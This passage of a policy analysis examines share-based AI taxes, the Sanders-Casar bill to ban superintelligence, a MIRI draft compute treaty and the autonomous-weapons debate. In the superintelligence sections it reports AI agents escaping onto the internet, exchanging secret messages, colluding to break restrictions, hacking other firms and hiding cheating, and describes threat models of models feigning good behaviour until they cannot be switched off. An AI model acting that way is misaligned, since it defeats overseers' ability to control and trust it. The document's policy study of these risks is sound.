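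That would require about $350 billion a year, and it isn't clear where the cash would come from. The bill provides only that no payout shall "require" a sale of the fund's shares, although Axios reports that the fund couldn't sell them. Regular sales would reduce the public's stake, and dividends are unlikely to be enough. Even if Nvidia paid out all its profit at the rate of its latest quarter, the fund's half would be about $131 billion a year.

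### One third or one half of the company

A 50% tax in shares could mean two things. If a company worth $1.75 trillion issued the public 50 new shares for every 100 outstanding, the public would own 50 out of 150, or one third, worth about $583 billion. If the shareholders instead handed over half of their existing shares, the public would own half, worth $875 billion.

Under the bill, the company must pay in newly issued shares, and the Treasury must hold 50% of all shares immediately after the payment. The company would therefore have to issue 100 new shares for every 100 outstanding, as the think tank American Action Forum also explains in *An End to AI Competition*. The public would then own 100 of every 200 shares, a stake worth $875 billion. No money would leave the company, so its total value would stay roughly the same and each old share would lose about half its value. A company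 that underpaid would instead owe a 60% stake, worth $1.05 trillion, and would have to issue 150 new shares for every 100 outstanding.

The company would owe the same tax whenever it issued shares later, including shares given to staff as pay. To raise $10 billion from investors, it would have to issue $20 billion of shares and give half to the fund. Existing shareholders would gain only if the company could turn the $10 billion into more than $20 billion of value. The tax would be a much heavier burden than a tax on rent, because it would also fall on investments that earn an ordinary return. Companies could avoid it by borrowing or reinvesting their profits, which would be easier for Nvidia than for a young developer.

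The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). It went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor. But about seven in ten Americans in a June survey said AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to such a fund, according to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. Trump has also proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that his commerce secretary supports a sovereign wealth fund, while his treasury secretary would put the shares into the savings accounts known as Trump Accounts.

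### Other ways to share in very large profits

An excess-profits tax is the closest practical substitute for a tax on economic rent. It applies only to profit above a benchmark, such as the company's average profit in earlier years or a fixed return on its capital. If a company with $100 billion of capital earned $60 billion and the law allowed a 10% return, the tax would apply to $50 billion. The United States used such taxes in both world wars, with rates up to 95% in the second.

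Today an excess-profits tax would bring in much more from Nvidia than from companies that train models but make little or no profit. The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz note in *Sharing the Algorithm* that technology companies often record losses for years and become very profitable only once they dominate a market. This is one of their reasons for having AI companies pay tax in shares, an idea that Sanders adopted.

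A progressive corporate tax charges a higher rate on larger profits. The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah has argued for one as a supplement to antitrust law. If the rate were 21% on a company's first $10 billion of profit and 50% on the rest, two companies that each earned $10 billion would pay $4.2 billion in total, but $7.1 billion if they merged. Unlike a tax on rent, a progressive tax would therefore discourage the merger. But the size of a company's profit doesn't show how much of it is rent. A cloud company that earned an ordinary return on a huge investment would pay the higher rate, while a small monopolist would not.

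Vincent, who researches ways to pay the public for its data, would tax the part of AI companies' rent that comes from data nobody paid for. Officials would presume that this part was, say, half, so a company that earned $10 billion of rent would be taxed on $5 billion. If it showed that half of the data behind its model's abilities came from licensed or similar sources, it would be taxed on $2.5 billion. This would give companies a reason to pay for data and keep records of it, but auditors would have to work out which data had made a model capable, and Vincent accepts that their answers will always be imperfect.

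*The Windfall Clause*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2020), proposes a promise instead of a tax. A company would commit in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, for example those above 1% of world output. That is now about $1.2 trillion a year, more than four times what Nvidia would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate. Companies give up little by making the promise while they still think such profits unlikely, and it should hardly affect their investment. But a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

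### What the AI companies propose

In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI suggested that the government create a public wealth fund, partly with contributions from AI companies. The fund would invest in those companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and send the returns directly to citizens (The Next Web, 2026). The paper, quoted in Fortune (2026), also mentions higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", which sounds like an excess-profits tax.

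OpenAI's Sam Altman was reported in July to have suggested that each leading AI company give the US government 5% of its shares (Moon, 2026). For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that would be $87.5 billion, a tenth of what Sanders would take. It would still be more than three times the combined $27 billion of the 30 investment deals that, by Schena's count, the Trump administration made between January 2025 and July 2026. Even if every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5%, a yearly payout at the rate he proposes would be only about $100 a person.

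Anthropic would wait longer, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5% unemployment, the government would let more people have publicly supported investment accounts and let those accounts hold stakes in AI companies. The paper lists sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing only as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment. The Sanders bill cites Anthropic as a supporter of a sovereign wealth fund, but the company warned in an earlier list of policy ideas that they weren't necessarily its positions.

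These offers are less binding than a windfall clause because none of the companies has promised to pay a fixed share of future profits whatever the government does. They would also put the money under national control, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues wanted it to benefit all of humanity.

### Whether a public stake spreads power

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that part ownership would give the public a kind of influence that regulation can't. Owners get information directly from the company and can act before it does harm, while regulators often react afterwards. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and shareholder votes could do that in a way that a tax on rent could not.

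However, the bill forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate competing companies. The fund could press one developer to delay a model, but pressing all of them to slow down together would probably break this rule. Amodei's proposed agreement would face much the same obstacle. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the rule, because the fund's representatives would pursue the same goals at every company. American law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors for a similar reason. If the rule were not enforced, the fund could slow the whole industry, but it could also weaken competition on price and quality.

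Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. It also buys from them, taxes them and can prosecute them, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The yearly payments would make this conflict worse, because if a new safety law reduced the companies' value by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and each person's payment would fall by about $100. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have a reason to keep AI companies from failing. The bill bans using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one from general taxes.

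The commission might not be independent of the president. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But if one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, it would control all the lists of candidates. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has also weakened limits on the president's power to remove officials. A president who controlled the commission would have half the votes at every large American AI company, in addition to the government's existing powers over them. People who fear state coercion more than market power would consider that worse than the present situation.

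In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the president already has arbitrary power over these companies, as the June order against Anthropic's models showed. They think a law with published votes and rules on conflicts of interest would be more predictable. This is a good reason to prefer the bill to private deals with the White House, but a weaker reason to have a public stake at all, because the bill wouldn't remove any of the powers they complain about.

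Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard voluntary stakes as a way for companies to bribe the administration into delaying regulation, and expect the shares to carry no votes. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, similarly suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A 5% stake without votes would give the government some financial interest in AI profits but no new way to restrain the companies. A fund that also owned many other businesses, as OpenAI suggests, would have less reason to protect AI companies in particular.

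### Objections about valuation, the Constitution and moving abroad

Taxing companies in shares avoids the common problem of valuation, because officials can take half the shares without knowing what they are worth. But officials would still have to decide which parts of a company belong to its AI business. Axios compares this to separating online from offline business in 1998, a distinction that soon stopped making sense. Companies would try to keep cash and valuable patents in the part that the fund didn't own.

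Axios also asks whether the tax would hurt ordinary savers. Someone with $50,000 of the affected shares in a retirement account would lose $25,000 and would need 25 annual payments of $1,000 to recover it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the cost would fall mainly on the shareholders most able to pay. People who own no shares would gain from the first payment.

The main constitutional objection is that the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, and Sanders offers none, as the Washington Examiner argues in *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab*. Supporters reply that the plan is a tax, and that taxes needn't be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax from oyster packers in shells. However, Maryland took only a tenth of the shells, and a court may view a half stake in a company differently.

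Companies could also argue that the levy is a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. A state with 3% of the population would have to supply 3% of the revenue even if it had no AI companies, which would make the tax unworkable. The bill tries to avoid this by taxing AI activity instead of share ownership. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect lawsuits on both points and note that the scope of the direct-tax rule is far from certain.

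Profit shifting is a bigger problem for taxes on profit than for a tax paid in shares. A company can reduce an excess-profits tax by moving patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and paying it large fees. This wouldn't reduce the value of a stake in the parent company, because the parent owns the subsidiary. The parent could try to move abroad, but the bill would usually still treat it as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and a substantial part of its business stayed in the United States. These rules would do little about founders who set up abroad from the start. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies offshore, and a new company that hoped to pass $200 million in sales would have a strong reason to go.

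## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Competition law changes how many companies build advanced AI, and taxes change who profits from it. Supporters of a prohibition think superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to build, whoever owns it. In September 2026, two members of Congress turned this view into a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States.

### Why supporters want a ban

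The argument starts from the fact that developers train AI rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until its answers score well, and developers then test the result. Nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to know what the model will do in situations the tests didn't cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, made the best-known recent version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a very capable system to pursue goals that its makers never intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch the system off, so it would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it, and passing a safety test would be weak evidence that it was safe.

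Supporters also think that one failure could be permanent. Engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes, but if a system could outwit everyone, people might be unable to correct the mistake. Even small risks add up. If each new generation of models had a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one such disaster over ten generations would be about 18%.

Finally, supporters expect competition to keep any single developer from stopping. They point to promises companies have already made. Meta said it would "stop development" of systems it couldn't operate safely, OpenAI said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, none of them had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises by September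 2026. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, but only by weeks.

The strongest recent evidence for the first step is the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their AI escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. These incidents show that developers can't reliably control their current models, but because people stopped the agents and repaired the damage, they don't show that a failure would be permanent. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, says governments shouldn't wait for another warning shot. That advice is sensible if the next failure could be permanent,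 but less so if developers can keep learning from small failures.

### From a one-sentence statement to a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was a broad consensus among scientists that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, signed it. So did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, the Democratic former national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people had signed within weeks.

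The conditions for lifting the ban are vague. It is unclear from the sentence whose agreement would make a scientific consensus, or whether a poll, an election or a referendum would show public buy-in. A small group of sceptical scientists could keep the ban in place for decades, and a government eager to lift it could choose experts who agree with it.

The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a ban when it ran the survey. Because the 64% includes people who would accept superintelligence if it were proven safe and controllable, the result supports the Statement better than it supports a permanent ban. Public unease about AI also has other causes. In a 2026 poll by the Associated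 Press and the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

The following spring, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the Statement in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released its text on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

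Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports their endorsements but says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

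In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked Andy Burnham's government to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

### What the bill would do

Under the bill, a system would be illegal if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. These are the two definitions of superintelligence in the bill's text, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

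The sponsors' first version, in Sanders and Casar's early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader. It described systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Its second definition included undermining the US government.

A further clause bans systems that show any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive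 humans and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits, and companies couldn't use one internally.

The bill would also immediately pause the development of advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Sanders used the same threshold in his wealth fund bill. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department. A president who opposed the pause could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and having it write weak rules.

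After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it. The department would monitor models for dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down, and supervise their removal, as well as the destruction of any superintelligence. These powers would help control dangerous systems but would also let the government decide which companies could stay in the industry.

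People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. According to Reason, the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so an engineer who knew that a training run might well produce a banned ability could be guilty even if she hoped it wouldn't.

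Finally, the department would have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and the United States would use tools such as export controls to stop others from building it. Sanders compares this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

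### What would already be illegal

The sponsors' first definition probably covers today's best models. They already do a broad range of tasks at least as well as most people: writing software, translating between languages and solving mathematical problems. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.

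The definition in the introduced bill is narrower, but its reach depends on which humans the AI must beat. Suppose regulators tested a model on 100 tasks, and it beat an ordinary person on 80 but the best specialist on only 20. The model would be illegal if the standard were ordinary people, but not if it were specialists. The choice of tasks matters just as much, because a test made up mostly of programming problems would make the model look more capable than it is overall.

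Today's models probably couldn't disempower humanity, so they would pass the second test. Proving that a model could do so would be difficult. Evaluators can check whether a model solves mathematical problems, but they can't safely let it try to overthrow a government. They would have to rely on simulations and tests of related skills such as hacking, and experts would disagree about what the results showed.

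The ban on precursors would reach much further than either definition, and by the sponsors' own account it already covers today's models. When they introduced the bill, they said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that leading developers disclosed that same month that AI was increasingly building the next version of itself. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. As Reason points out, the bill also bans a system that can "automate" research, so it could apply even if people dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. OpenAI's agents also tried to hide their cheating,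 which looks like the ability to deceive humans.

| Test | Would it cover today's best models? |
|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks (the sponsors' summary) | Probably |
| Beats humans in most domains or tasks (the introduced bill) | Depends on which people and tasks count |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity (the introduced bill) | Probably not |
| Shows one of the six precursor traits (the introduced bill) | Yes, by the sponsors' own account |
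| Trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (the pause) | Yes; xAI used about 50 times as much for Grok 4 |

The word "possess" could extend the ban to ordinary users. A student who downloaded one of the best open-weight models, which aren't far behind closed models at hacking, might be breaking the law. The ban on funding could also affect people who invest in AI companies. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. He is right about the pause, but current frontier models would remain legal only if courts interpreted the precursor clause narrowly.

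### A draft treaty that limits computing power

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, relies mainly on limits to training compute. The researchers would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but they chose the number of operations used in training because it is relatively easy to define and measure. The United States and China would lead the coalition.

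The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a tenth of the Sanders bill's threshold and about one five-hundredth of what xAI used to train Grok 4. OpenAI probably used about 20 times the limit to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. New general-purpose models would therefore be much smaller than those people use today.

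A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to post-training, in which developers train an existing model further, for instance to reason better or act as an agent. MIRI's researchers accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public. They think governments can still prevent major upgrades to those models, because the upgrades need a lot of computing.

Chip owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. OpenAI used about 100,000 times that much computing power at the end of 2025. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for training a large new model. But the same chips could reach the post-training limit in about six months, which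 makes illegal upgrades to existing models harder to prevent.

Article VIII would restrict some research, even if no one trains a large model. It covers work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. A method for training powerful models on thousands of home computers would do both, because the chip rules wouldn't cover it. Better algorithms would also let developers achieve more within the same limits. The article goes further than the Sanders bill, which bans systems rather than research. A mathematician who published a more efficient training method could violate the treaty without owning any chips. In the United States, such a rule would probably face a free-speech challenge.

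Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, whereas the bill's precursor clause could make them illegal. The treaty is stricter about future models, since the bill would let the new department approve larger ones that had none of the banned traits.

The idea of a global limit on training compute is older than either proposal. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) combined such a limit with an international enforcement agency, protection for whistleblowers, emergency plans and a promise not to start an AI arms race. MIRI's researchers also cite nuclear treaties as precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. A test above that size was illegal whatever its purpose, as a large training run would be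 under the draft treaty. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear explosion of a given size stays equally powerful, while the same amount of computing produces better AI as methods improve.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that nobody can ban something they can't define. Depending on the wording, a ban could cover today's chatbots or no existing system. The Sanders bill's sponsors, for example, changed their main definition within three weeks. The Statement on Superintelligence uses a much stricter standard, describing AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

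Supporters can reply that laws often set a broad standard and leave the details to an agency. Food regulators, for instance, enforce a general ban on unsafe food by setting limits for particular chemicals. A department of AI could choose the tests and the human experts that models must not beat. This works only if the tests detect danger in time, and a developer could discover that it had built a system capable of disempowering humanity only after building it. A ban that applies early enough has to rely on warning signs, such as training compute or the ability to automate research, so it will also restrict some harmless systems. Supporters would have a stronger case if they openly defended restricting those systems instead of implying that the ban affects only superintelligence.

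A ban could mean losing substantial benefits. ITIF (2026) warns that banning more capable AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower prices. In biology, useful research is hard to separate from dangerous research because the same basic ability could serve either purpose. The sponsors cite the use of AI to create new viruses as evidence that it could help make biological weapons. But in 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria, which doctors might one day use against infections that resist antibiotics.

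MIRI's researchers would leave existing models available, and a government could exempt specialised tools for medicine. These measures would preserve much of AI's benefit in the short run, but society would still miss out on any discoveries a more capable general model might make. A company could also exploit an exemption by training a broadly capable model and calling it a medical one.

A ban might also interfere with safety research. Researchers who study how AI deceives people need models that can deceive, and some hope to use AI to speed up alignment work. Under the precursor clause, an independent laboratory could break the law by possessing such a model. The department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so it would presumably need a legal way to let people study them. A clear licence for safety research would answer much of this objection.

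Even if a pause only delays the danger, as another objection holds, the delay can be valuable if researchers use the time well. In an invented example, faster AI progress would save 5 million lives a year through better medicine, and a pause would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, this would save 80 million lives on average, so a pause of up to 16 years would save more lives than slower medical progress would lose. If the pause reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the limit would be about 19 months. The calculation leaves out people not yet born, who strengthen the case for waiting, and other disasters that AI might help prevent, which weaken it.

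Nobody knows how much a pause would reduce the risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research would help a lot, but he doesn't want training to stop. A pause on all advanced models would give researchers more time but leave them with fewer advanced models to study.

A pause could even lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year. If companies kept buying enough chips to support that growth during a two-year pause, their first training runs afterwards could be 25 times as large as the last ones before it. The draft treaty would reduce this risk by capping the size of training runs while the treaty was in force. The Sanders bill has no similar cap once the pause ends, although the department could refuse to approve a run that was too large. Sanders's separate proposal to halt data-centre construction would also reduce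 the risk.

A permanent ban avoids the jump, but it would stay in force even if scientists learned to control superintelligence and the public agreed to building it. The Statement would allow people to build it at that point, whereas the bill would require Congress to repeal the ban first. Casar and Sanders may consider that a useful safeguard, since a future Congress could vote on the evidence. But the word "permanent" makes the bill harder to support for people who fear superintelligence only because nobody can control it yet.

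### Binding rules without a ban

Some groups take the danger seriously but don't support a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for pushing Congress to act but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wants an enforceable agreement between the United States and China. Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, has called for the two countries to agree on basic inspections and safety standards.

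Senator Josh Hawley, who rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies, introduced a less drastic bill that would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI unless they gave the government information about it and took part in an evaluation programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to congress.wiki. A full year of violations at that minimum would cost $365 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's reported annualised revenue in May. A company that size could treat the minimum fine as a business expense, so the rule would work only if courts imposed much larger fines.

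The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan, would set rules for frontier developers and define a role for independent organisations that verify safety.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes an international version of this middle position, a conditional treaty that uses training compute as an "initial filter". Models above the threshold would undergo audits, and national AI safety institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. Development could continue on any model that passed, regardless of its size.

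These proposals resemble the system the Sanders bill would set up after its pause, in which the new department would review plans and approve models. They differ mainly when the evidence is unclear. Under a licensing system, evaluators might approve a very capable model because they had found nothing wrong with it. Supporters of a ban don't trust that result, since a model could behave well because it detected that it was being tested. Supporters of licensing think evaluators can improve, and that a flexible rule is more likely to pass and to survive a change of government.

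In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he hopes some Republicans will support in the new Congress. Reason objects that the September bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. A skinny bill would have to specify how much of the work people must still do. An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in training code is already using AI to improve AI. At the other extreme, a model could choose the experiments, run them and train its successor without anyone checking the results. A law aimed only at the second case would leave most of today's research legal, but inspectors would need to see how each company divides its work between people and machines.

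## The case for prohibiting or restricting autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade discussing how much of a decision to attack a person must make, a question much like the one Casar's skinny bill raises about AI research. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that states use to restrict particular kinds of weapon.

A person launches an autonomous weapon and may describe its targets in advance, but its software determines what fits the description and when to strike. A drone that a pilot steers into a tank isn't autonomous in this sense, even if software helps the pilot aim.

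Many of the deaths that people cite in this debate involve drones with a person in control. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, according to the UN, but that humans still control such weapons, if very remotely. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but aren't yet widespread. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore have prevented few of the deaths so far. Its supporters want to act before the weapons become common. Armies have a practical reason to adopt them, because jamming the radio link makes a piloted drone useless but doesn't stop one that can finish an attack by itself.

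### The humanitarian, legal and strategic arguments

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, worries most about weapons that target people. The law of war protects civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. A tank stays recognisable as a tank, but a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier about to surrender. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

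Attacks on objects can also go wrong, because some objects are military targets only for a while. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. If the bus goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes, the weapon kills the passengers. The ICRC would therefore let autonomous weapons attack only things that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.

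Another argument is that autonomous weapons could make it hard to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they cause. If a weapon kills a family in circumstances its commander couldn't have foreseen, a court will struggle to convict the commander, since most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and it can't try the weapon. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. Governments on both sides accept that responsibility can't pass to a machine, but they disagree about whether existing law is enough to keep it with a person.

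Better technology might reduce all these problems, but the ICRC also has an ethical objection that would apply even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "a moral red line that we cannot cross".

The strategic argument is that autonomous weapons will spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some of them, unlike nuclear weapons, are easy to buy or even build, including for criminals. This is a reason to act early, but a treaty between states would not directly bind criminals.

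The ICRC also expects weapons built for war to end up in policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. This is especially relevant to AI power because soldiers sometimes refuse a ruler's order to fire on protesters, and autonomous weapons would remove that check.

### The argument that existing law is enough

Russia and the United States say that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already covers these weapons. The law requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions before attacking. Armies may not use a weapon that can't meet these requirements, whether or not it uses AI.

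The US delegation also argues that no single standard of human control would suit every weapon. A system that shoots down drones may need less human input during an attack than an armed drone circling over a city. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, describes this position and the related fear that fixed standards would handicap the United States against enemies that ignored them.

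Autonomous weapons might save civilians. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that they could significantly reduce the harm done in war, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and it can wait for a closer look at a suspicious vehicle because losing the machine costs only money. If such weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do in the same situations, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths.

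Comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers requires error rates, which armies rarely publish. The case for autonomy is strongest in missile defence, when a crew may have only seconds to react and few civilians are nearby. Success there would be little evidence that a machine could recognise a surrendering soldier.

The Lieber Institute article illustrates the American approach with a destroyer in the Red Sea. The ship launches a munition that finds and tracks a suspected hostile vessel, and an operator decides whether it should attack. The example is a weak argument against a rule requiring human control, because the operator's decision would probably satisfy such a rule.

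The article's evidence from Gaza is more troubling for the American position. Israel's Lavender system marked tens of thousands of people as targets, and operators often spent only about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. The system reportedly misidentified about one in ten of the people it named. Lavender wasn't an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes, but it shows how easily a flexible duty to use "appropriate" judgement can become a formality when there are too many targets. A treaty that merely required a person to press a button would have the same weakness.

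### Prohibiting some weapons and restricting others

Most of the governments that want new law favour banning the worst autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the CCW's group of government experts, would, for example, ban the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise can't comply with humanitarian law. It would also ban using any autonomous weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Armies could use other autonomous weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

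This would require a commander to judge whether the attack is legal before launching the weapon. The commander would have to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and know what the weapon can and can't do. These limits matter even if the weapon is fairly accurate. If it misidentifies one target in 50, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% over five attacks and about 87% over 100.

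A designer would have to make those limits hold. The weapon couldn't significantly change its own mission, for example by learning during the attack, without human intervention. People would have to be able to switch it off in time, or it would need a way to disable or destroy itself. A timer would be useful if jamming cut a drone off from its operator. The designer would also have to provide controls that operators understand and help reduce bias in the data and people's tendency to trust machines too readily.

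A gun that defends a warship against missiles would be legal. The captain could switch it on when radar showed an attack, limit it to fast incoming objects within three kilometres, and turn it off ten minutes later. The gun would select its own targets, but the captain would know in advance what they would be.

If a commander released 200 drones over a city for two days to attack anyone who moved or dressed like an enemy fighter, and the drones changed their criteria for identifying fighters during the attack, the commander couldn't know whom they would kill. The draft would therefore prohibit the attack.

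The draft would allow some weapons that the ICRC's proposals would ban. For example, it would allow an automatic gun to guard a fenced strip of land that civilians can't enter, if the gun's commander could anticipate and limit its effects. The ICRC would ban the gun because a person's presence triggers it. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those that humans can't adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

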